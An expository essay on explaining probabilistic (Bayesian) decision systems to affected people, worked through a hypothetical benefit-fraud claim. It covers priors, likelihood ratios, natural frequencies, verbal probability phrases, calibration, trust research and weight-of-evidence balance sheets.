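# Explaining the individual decisions of probabilistic systems to the people they affect

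## Decisions made from probabilities and the people who ask for reasons

A probabilistic decision system computes the probability that something is true of a person, for example that a claim is fraudulent, a patient is ill or a borrower will default. An organisation then acts on that probability, usually by comparing it with a threshold. The affected person is the one the decision is about. They rarely operate the system and often never see the probability. Explaining an individual decision means telling the affected person, or someone else, why the system produced the output it did in that case.

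Some of the best-documented examples come from welfare offices. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports tested Amsterdam's Smart Check model and described it in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model computed a risk score from 15 recorded facts about an applicant, and every application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. Investigators could then demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting and visit the home, but a flag did not mean rejection. The city shelved the model in November 2023, after a pilot that mostly produced more investigations. Lighthouse Reports also found that between 2017 and 2021 Rotterdam ranked every benefit recipient by a score computed from 315 inputs and referred the top 10 percent for investigation.

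Britain is more cautious, at least in its official statements. In a written answer from October, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said that it uses no artificial intelligence or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick claims for review, with staff making all decisions. The two statements are compatible, since a review need not be a fraud investigation, but a claimant whom the model picks will still want to know why.

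### From evidence to belief to action

The calculation starts from a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before anyone considers the evidence in the case. The evidence consists of findings, each of them the observed value of one variable: the patient has a fever, the address on the form differs from the one in the register. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the findings to give a posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence is in. The rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

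posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 100, and a test comes back positive for 90 percent of the ill and 9 percent of the healthy. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 90/9, or 10. Multiplying them gives odds of 10 to 99 after a positive test, or about a 9 percent probability that the patient has the disease. The test is informative, but the patient is probably still well because the disease is rare.

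A system can therefore go wrong by ignoring priors. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) gives the example of mononucleosis, which is fairly common, and Hodgkin's disease, which is rare. The two can look similar in a lymph node biopsy, so a doctor who forgets how common each one is may treat the wrong disease. Amsterdam had a version of this problem with Smart Check. More than half of the past cases the city used to train it were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's ordinary process flagged only around 7 percent of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports thought it unsurprising that the resulting scores were off.

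Several findings are combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios. This is valid only if, once it is known whether the hypothesis is true, learning one finding does not change the probability of another. (The logarithm of a finding's likelihood ratio is its weight of evidence, and adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.) The condition is often false, and some people called the method "Idiot's Bayes", but it worked rather well. Henrion and colleagues cite a program from the 1970s for acute abdominal pain that averaged over 90 percent correct diagnoses, compared with 65 to 80 percent for expert physicians.

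A Bayesian network lets the modeller drop the condition where it fails. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. For example, arrows might run from a box marked "fraud" to three others marked "address", "bank account" and "employer record". The table for fraud holds one number, the prior. Each of the other tables holds two, the probabilities of the finding if the claim is fraudulent and if it is honest. That makes seven numbers, whereas listing the probability of every combination of the four yes-or-no variables would take fifteen. The system calculates the probability of any one combination by multiplying the matching entries from each table.

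Leaving out an arrow between address and bank account also makes an assumption, that the two are unrelated once we know whether there was fraud. But someone who has just moved house may well have changed both for honest reasons, and simple multiplication then counts one event as two grounds for suspicion. A modeller can account for this by adding a box for moving house, with arrows to both findings, and filling in larger tables.

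To choose an action from a posterior, the organisation also needs a loss for each combination of action and outcome. It calculates each action's expected loss by weighting the losses by the probabilities of the outcomes, then takes the action with the smallest expected loss. When there are only two actions, this amounts to applying a threshold to the posterior.

### A benefit claim

A hypothetical benefit office must either pay a claim or hold it for investigation. It starts with a prior probability of 5 percent that the claim is fraudulent. It has found that the address does not match the register, the bank account is new, and the employer's record matches what the claimant wrote.

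| Finding | Probability if the claim is fraudulent | Probability if the claim is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Address mismatch | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| New bank account | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Matching employer record | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The address and the account count against the claimant, and the employer record counts in their favour. The office treats the three as independent given whether the claim is fraudulent, so its model is the small network with three arrows. Paying a fraudulent claim costs 2,000 euros, and holding an honest one costs 500. Paying an honest claim or holding a fraudulent one costs nothing.

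These inputs determine the posterior and the action, and each can be disputed. In its October answer to the UK Parliament, the DWP put benefit fraud at 2.2 percent, down from a peak of 3.0 percent in the financial year ending 2022. The 2.2 percent is less than half the example's prior, though it is unclear from the answer whether it is a share of claims or of money. The 500 euros is a judgement that has to cover whatever an honest claimant suffers while waiting for the money. An office that counted only its own staff time would set it lower and hold more claims.

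### What there is to explain

A claimant who asks why the office is holding her claim could be asking for several different things. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) sorts explanations into those of the evidence, the model and the reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) adds explanations of the decision.

In this vocabulary, explaining the evidence means finding the state of the unobserved variables that best accounts for the findings. A doctor does this when she asks which disease would produce a patient's symptoms. In the benefit claim, fraud is the only unobserved variable, so the explanation can only be "fraudulent" or "honest", whichever is more probable. If the box for moving house were added, the explanation could be closer to an account of what happened, such as that the claimant is honest and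 has recently moved.

An explanation of the model describes the system's variables, arrows and tables as they stand before any case arrives. Here the claimant would learn that the office assumes one claim in twenty is fraudulent and expects an address mismatch in 60 percent of fraudulent claims and 10 percent of honest ones. Every claimant would get the same explanation. Its two uses, according to Lacave and Díez, are helping experts build and correct a model and teaching newcomers about the subject.

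The reasoning is how the system reached its result in this case. An explanation of it can justify the result by showing how each finding changed the probability. It can also show why the system did not give a result the user expected, by naming the findings that counted against that result and those that would have been needed for it. Or it can answer a hypothetical question, such as what the probability of fraud would have been if the address had matched.

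Explaining the decision means asking whether the evidence is enough to act on and, if not, what else the office should find out. Knowing what is missing may be most useful to the claimant, since providing a tenancy agreement might release the payment.

The boundaries between these kinds of explanation are not always clear. Derks and de Waal imagine a refused borrower who asks which features of his risk profile contributed most to the refusal. They classify the question under evidence, but by the definitions of Lacave and Díez it belongs to reasoning. The practical problem is that a full answer to one question can leave another unanswered. A claimant who received every table in the office's model would still have to work out for herself why her claim was held.

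All of this assumes that the system contains something a person could read. In a Bayesian network, an explanation can quote the prior and the table entries that produce the posterior, so a faithful explanation, one that reports the computation the system actually made, is possible in principle. A neural network computes its output from many learned weights, and no single weight represents anything like "the share of honest claimants with a new bank account". Researchers therefore apply a separate method after the fact. Derks and de Waal mention two. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) studies how the prediction behaves near the one case, and layer-wise relevance propagation sends the prediction back through the network's layers by a set of fixed rules. Both methods reconstruct the network's computation and may misdescribe it.

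The advantage of a Bayesian network is real but easy to overstate. The network follows probability theory, and Lacave and Díez judge this kind of reasoning less familiar to people, and so harder to explain, than methods that imitate human experts. An accurate explanation of the network's reasoning may therefore confuse the reader, and it will also reproduce any errors in the network's probability tables.

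### Physicians were the first audience

The demand for explanations began in medicine. MYCIN, a program of the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended treatment by chaining rules together. A physician could type "why" when the program asked for a fact and "how" when it announced a conclusion, and it replied with the relevant rule in something like English. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) describes MYCIN as the first expert system with a real explanation capability. The review also gives the standard argument for explanations, which is that without them users cannot reject a wrong recommendation and will hesitate to accept a right one.

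Early Bayesian programs made good diagnoses, but they were displaced by programs like MYCIN, which used its own "certainty factors" rather than Bayesian inference. Henrion and colleagues list several reasons, including the Bayesian programs' poor interfaces and restrictive assumptions. Another was that numerical inference differs from the way people reason, which made results hard to explain to the users who were supposed to trust them.

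For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 demands on a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice rated highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis rated second lowest, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The sample was local and partly self-selected: 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 came from a group of Stanford faculty and affiliates, 41 percent of whom replied. The survey also recorded what physicians said they wanted, which is weaker evidence than how they would act when given an explanation.

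The top demand was for explanations to "physician users", and none of the fifteen demands concerned explanations to patients. Elsewhere, the questionnaire mentioned patients as people who might blame the computer for errors or think less of their doctor.

When Bayesian networks made probability popular again in the 1980s, research on explaining them was still aimed at much the same audience. PATHFINDER, a program for pathologists, drew a bar to show how strongly each possible finding favoured one disease over another, and its users needed some knowledge of probability to read it. Lacave and Díez found no explanation method for Bayesian networks that adapted to what the user knew, even by separating novices from experienced users. Nearly two decades later, Derks and de Waal still described the use of such methods as mostly ad hoc, and organised their own scheme around the questions of "the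 decision-maker".

### Operators, auditors and affected persons

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that calling a system interpretable makes no sense without saying to whom. The paper distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system, from the people who build it to those whose data trained it. Three audiences matter most when explaining individual decisions.

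The operator uses the system and, in a benefit office, often acts on its output as well, though Tomsett and colleagues treat these as separate roles, operators and "executors". A caseworker needs to check that the inputs are right and to judge, probably within minutes, whether to follow the output in this case. The City of Amsterdam designed Smart Check for caseworkers, and describes it in the Dutch register of government algorithms as supporting them and making clear which data led to the label.

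Record-keeping and explanations of the model matter more to an auditor, who looks at many decisions, often long after they were made. Tomsett and colleagues note that an investigator needs the exact explanation that was available at the time of the decision, and may want to try altered inputs on that version of the system. Preserving the ability to do this can take a lot of resources if the developers keep updating the model.

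The affected person wants to know why the decision was made, and often wants to challenge or change it. A loan applicant, for example, would like to learn how to get a lower risk score, but the lender may fear that applicants who understand the score too well will game it. An explanation that helps one side can harm the other, which is one reason the law partly determines how much explanation the affected person gets.

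Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of such systems to learn what affected people ask. Half, mostly job-seekers and personnel counsellors, considered an algorithm that predicts employment, and the other half, mostly retirees and care workers, considered a health wristband for the elderly. Each could question a researcher before voting on whether to adopt the system. The largest group of questions, 187, concerned technical specifications, but many of those came only after the researchers had handed out a prepared list of questions. Even without the list, participants asked which facts the employment algorithm considered, how it weighed them, and how quickly somebody could correct a mistake. One counsellor asked, "What are the options for correction?" People who saw high risks tended to ask what the system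 was for, while those who saw low risks asked how to use it. Eleven of the twelve people who considered the wristband voted to adopt it, compared with only five of the twelve who considered the employment algorithm.

None of these people had just had a payment stopped, and only six questions were about how the system would handle a particular case. The study is therefore better evidence of what people want to know about a system than about a decision. Still, it suggests that a posterior and a list of findings, however well explained, will leave some of a claimant's questions unanswered, such as those about the office and its motives.

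*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that schemes that sort people by role fail to separate what people know from what they need. It proposes describing separately the kinds of knowledge a person has and the setting in which she has it. In the benefit claim, for example, the caseworker may use likelihood ratios daily while the claimant may never have heard of them, but only the claimant knows that she moved in with her sister in March.

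## Stating the belief and its uncertainty

The benefit office knows nothing about the sister, only its three findings. Its prior of 5 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The address mismatch is 0.6/0.1 = 6 times as probable if the claim is fraudulent as if it is honest, and the new bank account is 0.6/0.2 = 3 times as probable. The matching employer record is half as probable, 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The office multiplies:

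combined likelihood ratio = 6 × 3 × 0.5 = 9

posterior odds = 1/19 × 9 = 9/19

Odds of 9 to 19 correspond to a probability of 9/(9 + 19), or about 32 percent. The office now thinks fraud is much more likely than before, but it still thinks the claim is probably honest. If its letter mentions only the 32 percent, the claimant has to work out for herself that the office sees about a 68 percent chance that her claim is honest.

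The same calculation works with counts. Imagine 10,000 claims, and keep only those that share each finding in turn:

| Claims remaining | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 500 | 9,500 |
| Address mismatch | 300 | 950 |
| New bank account as well | 180 | 190 |
| Matching employer record as well | 72 | 152 |

Of the 224 claims that look like this one, 72, or 32 percent, are fraudulent. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. Because they are counted from the whole population, they already reflect how rare fraud is. The statement "60 of every 100 fraudulent claims and 10 of every 100 honest ones have an address mismatch" also uses whole numbers, but these are not natural frequencies, because they count 100 claims of each kind even though honest claims are nineteen times as common.

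### "Nine times more probable"

The office could truthfully say that the claim is 32 percent likely to be fraudulent, or that these three findings are nine times as probable if the claim is fraudulent as if it is honest. The second statement compares how often all three findings appear together in each group, which is in 72 of the 500 fraudulent claims (14.4 percent) and 152 of the 9,500 honest ones (1.6 percent).

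A caseworker in a hurry may hear "nine times more probable" as odds of nine to one that the claimant is cheating, which is a probability of 90 percent. That would be correct only if half of all claims were fraudulent. Ignoring the prior is called base-rate neglect. A closely related mistake, the transposed conditional, swaps the two halves of a statement. "Only 1.6 percent of honest claims look like this" becomes "there is only a 1.6 percent chance that this claim is honest", when the real figure is 68 percent. A smaller mistake is to say that the probability of fraud rose ninefold. The odds did, but the probability rose only about sixfold, from 5 to 32 percent.

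Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, give the example of a fever that doubles the odds of flu, which also means that the fever is twice as likely in someone who has flu as in someone who does not. Neither statement includes the base rate of flu. They argue for showing this prior separately from the evidence because people, including experts, often neglect it. When they tested such explanations on ten machine learning practitioners, most could use them, but some struggled with the idea of a prior, which claimants are unlikely to find easier.

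### Counts against percentages

In the standard experiment, people read how common an illness is, how often a test detects it and how often the test gives a false alarm. They then try to work out the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which about 4 percent of people found the right answer when given probabilities and about 24 percent when given natural frequencies.

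How much natural frequencies help varies a lot. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that in one of the first experiments, from 1995, 48 percent of participants answered correctly with frequencies and 22 percent with probabilities. Among the students in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, the figures were 68 and 36 percent. But *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* reports three online studies in which everyone received natural frequencies and only 14 to 17 percent answered correctly. That paper argues that researchers have often overestimated how much frequencies help the general population, and benefit claimants are closer to the general population than to university students.

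Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Some say that people evolved to learn from counts of events, and that counts also shorten the arithmetic. Others say that counts make it obvious that the 72 claims are part of the 224, in which case a diagram showing the same thing should help too. Fenwick and colleagues think both explanations leave out skill. Visual aids and training improve answers in either format, and the students in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* went from 36 to 64 percent correct with probabilities after one hour of training. An office could train its caseworkers for an hour, but it cannot train everyone whose claim it holds.

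Nearly all these experiments ask people to calculate the posterior themselves. A benefit office can do the calculation and tell the claimant that 72 of 224 similar claims are fraudulent, which more people would probably understand than the low scores suggest. The scores are better evidence of how well claimants would do if the office published its tables and left the calculation to them.

An office also cannot tell whether people understood a letter by asking if it was useful. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody given percentages interpreted the results correctly, while almost 30 percent of those given naturally sampled frequencies did. Yet the two groups gave the information similar ratings for usefulness.

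### Putting the probability into words

Many people prefer to write "unlikely" rather than "32 percent". Lacave and Díez describe an early system, built by Christopher Elsaesser, that translated probabilities into phrases. It used "almost certain" for 0.91 to 0.99 and "improbable" for 0.09 to 0.18. It described changes in probability by their ratio, so a probability that had grown at least fivefold became "a great deal more likely".

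This was a guess about how people use such phrases, and an experiment from 1989 suggested that it was wrong. Elsaesser and Henrion (2013), in *How Much More Probable is "Much More Probable"?*, gave technical staff at the MITRE Corporation pairs of probabilities, such as a fall from 5 to 1 percent, and asked them to choose the phrase that best described each change. There were eight phrases, four for increases and four for decreases. Nineteen people judged 747 pairs between them. Their choices followed the difference between the two probabilities more closely than the ratio of the probabilities or of the odds. For increases, the boundaries were roughly these:

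| Rise in percentage points | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Under 9 | A little more likely |
| 9 to 18 | Somewhat more likely |
| 18 to 32 | Quite a bit more likely |
| Over 32 | A great deal more likely |

The probability of fraud in the benefit claim rose by 27 percentage points, so fraud is "quite a bit more likely" than before. Under the older rule, it would be "a great deal more likely", since the probability grew sixfold. The two rules differ more for rare events. A rise from 1 to 5 percent is fivefold, so it is "a great deal" under the older rule, but these respondents would have called it "a little". Fraud detection systems work mostly with low probabilities, so a rule based on ratios will tend to make those probabilities sound alarming.

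The fitted boundaries matched 72 percent of the respondents' choices, but these were the same choices used to draw the boundaries. The sample was small and highly educated, and the events were abstract, with names like "Event A". The experiment also did not test whether a reader given the phrase would recover roughly the right numbers, which is what an explanation most needs. A phrase chosen by difference describes only the change in belief. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises a 5 percent prior by 27 percentage points but a 0.1 percent prior by less than one, so the same strong evidence could be "quite a bit" in one case and "a little" in the other. Elsaesser and Henrion recommend that a real system be able to supply the numbers behind any phrase, which seems right.

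Readers turn verbal probabilities into numbers that differ systematically from what the writer meant, a finding that *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) describes as well established. According to Dhami and Mandel's *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, printing a numeric range beside each word does not remove the imprecision. Translation adds further differences. In *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022), speakers of five languages drew the proportion each expression suggested to them. The proportions for "likely" and "probable" were lower in French, German, Mandarin and Arabic than in English, in some cases below half. A benefit office that writes to people in several languages could therefore easily convey different probabilities to them.

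Words for probability also suggest what to do. "There is some chance of fraud" and "fraud is unlikely" can both describe 32 percent, but the first sounds like a reason to hold the claim and the second like a reason to pay it. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than a recommendation. Numbers were more credible than words when a forecast gave a low probability and proved inaccurate, but less credible when such a forecast proved accurate. For a letter to a claimant, the number still seems safer, with words added to explain which conclusion it supports: "about 32 percent, so we think your claim is probably honest".

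### How firm is the 32 percent?

The office had to estimate all seven numbers behind the posterior. Suppose it checked 100 honest claims and found an address mismatch in 10. A standard 95 percent interval for the true share then runs from about 5.5 to 17 percent. Changing only this table entry to the low end of the interval raises the posterior from 32 to 46 percent, and changing it to the high end lowers the posterior to 21 percent. The prior matters as much. If it could be anything from 2 to 10 percent, the posterior could be anything from 16 to 50 percent.

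A probability and the interval around it express different kinds of uncertainty. The 32 percent expresses how unsure the office is about this claim, and the interval shows how far that figure might move if the office had better data. If one office arrived at 32 percent after checking 100 past claims and another after checking 100,000, the claimant would have more reason to dispute the first office's figure.

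Such an interval covers only errors in the estimates and assumes that the model's structure is right. Suppose that half of the honest claimants with an address mismatch also have a new bank account, because both followed from a move, whereas the office's model assumes 20 percent. Then 380 honest claims in 10,000, not 152, would look like this one. If nothing else changed, only 72 of 452 such claims, or 16 percent, would be fraudulent, which is outside the interval of 21 to 46 percent. Collecting more data for the same tables would narrow the interval without correcting the mistake.

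The office can catch such a mistake by checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. It would thoroughly investigate all the claims to which it gave about 32 percent and see whether about 32 in 100 were fraudulent. If only 16 in 100 were, every letter quoting 32 percent would be wrong, even if it reported the calculation accurately. Amsterdam's Smart Check was trained on unrepresentative cases and probably had this kind of fault.

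Calibration is hard to check because an office that investigates only the claims it holds never learns how many of the claims it paid were fraudulent. It would have to investigate some of the paid claims too, preferably chosen at random. Even well-calibrated probabilities can be useless for deciding which claims to hold. If 5 percent of claims were fraudulent, an office that gave every claim a 5 percent probability of fraud would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't use that number to choose between them.

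### One claimant and 223 others

The claimant might accept all of this and still say it has nothing to do with her. Her claim is either fraudulent or honest, and the behaviour of 223 other people cannot change what she did.

She is right that the 32 percent is not a property of her claim. It is what the office can reasonably believe knowing only the three findings, and it would go to 0 or 100 if the office learned the truth. But that doesn't make the figure irrelevant to her. A patient choosing between operations with 95 and 70 percent survival rates has good reason to prefer the first, even though she will either live or die. If group frequencies had no bearing on individual cases, her choice would be arbitrary.

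A better version of the objection is about which group to use. The claimant belongs to the 224, but also to the people who moved in with a relative in March, among whom fraud may be much less common. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower group is usually more relevant, but it contains fewer past cases to estimate from, and a detailed enough description fits only her. There is no general rule for how narrow the group should be. The 32 percent is therefore provisional, though still meaningful. The office should tell her which facts it used to define the group, so that she can point out any relevant fact it missed.

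There is also a moral objection. Even if the figure is exactly right, 152 honest people in every 10,000 will have their money delayed because they resemble people who cheated. Probability theory can't resolve this objection, and its strength depends largely on what the office does with the figure. Using the 32 percent to decide whom to telephone is fairly easy to defend, but it is harder to defend treating it as a finding that this claimant committed fraud.

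### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Organisations often fear that stating uncertainty will reduce trust. The best-known test of this is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the estimate, while others also saw either a numerical range or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range was not statistically significant.

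In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures, first in 12 countries and then in Britain. The table shows how much trust changed relative to a plain estimate, in standard deviations of people's ratings or a closely comparable measure.

| Experiment | Range: trust in number | Range: trust in source | Sentence: trust in number | Sentence: trust in source |
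|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments pooled | −0.15 | Not significant | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries, 10,519 people | −0.11 | Not significant | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain, 2,309 people | Not significant | Not significant | −0.25 | Not significant |

In their fifth experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed 1,531 readers of the live BBC News website different versions of an article on unemployment. Giving a range made the unemployment figure seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. In Kerr and colleagues' British study, people found a forecast of deaths more uncertain than an estimate of current deaths, but trusted it no less. That is mildly reassuring for lenders, whose systems forecast defaults.

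On this evidence, an office should write "32 percent, and probably between 21 and 46" rather than "32 percent, though this is uncertain". The vague wording reduces trust more and gives the reader less information. Admitting that the underlying evidence is poor may reduce trust even further. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) found that people trusted a figure less, and used it less, when they learned that the evidence was of low or uncertain quality. Some loss of trust is appropriate in that case, because a figure based on poor evidence deserves less trust.

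The effect may also depend on what the reader already believes. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, tested this with 600 people on COVID-19 vaccines and 1,001 on extreme weather. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and raised it among those who did not. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern for immigration figures, possibly because their texts were less controversial. If the newer result also holds for benefit claims, admitting doubt would make an honest claimant, who knows the suspicion is wrong, trust the office more, and would make a caseworker who already suspected her trust the figure less.

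Pooled results suggest that the average effect of stating uncertainty on trust in the source is close to zero. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts lowered it by 0.12. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found no overall effect across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results on their own. The overall result was the same when the analysis included only the seven studies without major methodological flaws. Most of the 28 studies used invented situations with no real communicator.

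Almost all of this research is about public statistics, such as unemployment figures, rather than decisions about the reader. The experiment closest to an individual decision is in *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* (Recchia, Moser and Freeman, 2024), which asked 1,777 people in Britain to imagine a diagnosis of kidney cancer and showed them an online tool that estimated the benefit of surgery. Some versions included a warning that "the true benefits to you may be higher or lower", and others a warning that the tool was less well tested for people like the reader. Neither warning measurably changed trust in the tool. People's general trust in doctors, scientists and health institutions mattered far more, explaining about 9 percent of the variation in how trustworthy they found it. A claimant who already distrusts the benefit office may therefore distrust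 its 32 percent estimate whether or not it comes with a range.

Hiding the doubt also does harm, though the harm may take longer to appear. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial of vaccine announcements, found that a confident announcement can do better at first but cause damage later if the confidence was unwarranted. This risk is especially high for a benefit office, because by its own figures about two in three of the claims it puts on hold on these findings will turn out to be honest.

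## Dividing the belief among the pieces of evidence

A claimant who learns that the office puts the chance of fraud at 32 percent may next ask how much of that comes from her address. The likelihood ratios of 6, 3 and 0.5 already give a kind of answer, but they combine by multiplication, and it is easier to think about shares that add up. Taking the logarithm of both sides of Bayes' rule turns the multiplication into addition:

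log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The last term is the weight of evidence. It is positive for a finding that favours the hypothesis and negative for one that counts against it. When there are several findings, each adds its own term.

### Why the logarithm

I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), argued that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is essentially the only way to measure the strength of evidence. Apart from a free choice of units, it is the only measure that meets three requirements. A finding's weight should depend only on how probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The posterior should depend only on the prior and the weight. And the weights of two findings should add up to the weight of both together. For the weights to add up, anyone weighing the second finding must treat the first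 as already known. This makes no difference if the two are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

In 1941, Alan Turing used likelihood ratios for codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where Good worked with him. Turing proposed the name "ban" for a factor of ten. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, so a finding's weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A finding that doubles the odds has a weight of about 3 decibans. Good thought that one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight a person could perceive. He also conjectured that juries, doctors and most educated citizens would eventually state their judgements in such terms, but there is little sign of that yet.

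Turing noticed that if a hypothesis is false, the likelihood ratio in its favour averages exactly 1. Among honest claimants, the address check gives a ratio of 6 for the 10 percent with a mismatch and 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, for the other 90 percent. The average is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Good recommends using this property to check the arithmetic. The average weight is negative, at about −2.4 decibans, so honest claimants as a group benefit from the address check, but it counts against the tenth of them whose addresses do not match.

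### A balance sheet for the claim

In 1984, David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones suggested laying out the weights as a balance sheet, with the evidence for a diagnosis on one side and the evidence against it on the other. Both worked on GLADYS, which Knill-Jones, Crean and colleagues (1988), in *Evaluation of a statistical diagnostic system (GLADYS)*, describe as a computer aid for diagnosing and managing dyspepsia. The sheet for the benefit claim, in decibans, looks like this:

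| Item | For fraud | Against fraud | Running total | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | 12.8 | −12.8 | 5% |
| Address mismatch | 7.8 | | −5.0 | 24% |
| New bank account | 4.8 | | −0.2 | 49% |
| Matching employer record | | 3.0 | −3.2 | 32% |
| Total | 12.6 | 15.8 | −3.2 | 32% |

The largest entry is the prior, which favours the claimant. A letter that listed only the three findings would omit it and show her 12.6 decibans against her and only 3.0 for her.

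The sheet also shows how close the decision was. Given the office's losses, it should hold a claim when the odds of fraud exceed 500 to 2,000, which is a probability of 20 percent, or −6.0 decibans. This claim is 2.8 decibans above that threshold. The mismatch and the new account each add more than 2.8 decibans, so the office would have paid the claim if it had known about only one of them.

Many people have already been scored on a version of this sheet. A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for each answer, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off. Lenders often choose the scale so that every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. If the same scale measured the odds that the claimant is honest, the mismatch would lower her score by 52 points, the new account would lower it by 32 and the employer record would raise it by 20. The prior would be part of the base score that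 everyone receives.

The points usually come from logistic regression, which fits all the answers together, so they may already allow for some overlap between the answers. The office's weights come from separate tables and do not allow for overlap. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that a logistic regression's coefficients can serve as weights of evidence, but only on the assumption that the findings do not interact. The regression model contains no figure for how often honest applicants have a new bank account.

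### Leaving a finding out

If the claimant thinks the address mismatch is a clerical error, she may care less about its weight than about what the office would believe without it. The office can find out by removing the mismatch's likelihood ratio and recalculating the posterior, which falls to 7.3 percent. Removing the new account instead lowers the posterior to 13.6 percent, and removing the employer record raises it to 48.6 percent.

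This differs from asking what would happen if the address turned out to match. A matching address is evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio of 0.44, and would bring the posterior down to 3.4 percent. So an office that promises to "disregard" a disputed finding offers the claimant less than one that promises to correct it.

INSITE, a program that Suermondt described in 1992, ranks findings by a "cost of omission". It measures how far the probabilities of all the outcomes move when a finding F is removed from the evidence E, using cross-entropy. In the form that Lacave and Díez give, the formula becomes:

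cost of omitting F = sum over outcomes d of P(d | E) × log [P(d | E) / P(d | E without F)]

For the address mismatch, with logarithms to base 2, this is 0.321 × log(0.321/0.073) + 0.679 × log(0.679/0.927), or 0.38 bits. The figure is 0.16 bits for the new account and 0.08 bits for the employer record. Cross-entropy is never negative, so INSITE separately records the direction in which each finding moves the probabilities. If removing a finding moves them in the opposite direction from removing all the evidence, as it does for the employer record, the program marks that finding as conflicting with the rest.

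Cross-entropy works for any number of outcomes, so it is useful when a patient might have one of ten diseases. Šutovský (2013), in *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks*, reports two objections that Chajewska and Draper raised in 1998. The first is that cross-entropy is not a true distance, because it changes when the two distributions are swapped. In the benefit claim, swapping them changes the values (0.26, 0.13 and 0.08) but not the ranking. The second is that the measure ignores the prior. Chajewska and Draper wanted to judge a short explanation by how much of the change from prior to posterior it covers. By one of their measures, the mismatch alone covers 70 percent of that change, because it raises the probability from 5 to 24 percent.

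Removing findings one at a time can mislead. The new account triples the odds of fraud and the employer record halves them, so together they raise the odds by only half. Removing both shifts the belief by 0.02 bits, less than removing either one. INSITE can detect this by testing every subset of the findings, but the number of subsets doubles with each added finding. When a full search would take too long, the program tests findings one at a time and then checks whether the ones it has dropped matter together.

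With a threshold of, say, 0.05 bits, INSITE would classify the address mismatch as "sufficient", meaning that it gives nearly the same result as all the evidence. The office could then write truthfully that the probability of fraud is about what the mismatch alone would suggest. But the claimant would not learn that her bank account had counted against her or that her employer's record had helped. Since she may want to contest the decision, a shorter letter does not seem to justify leaving this out.

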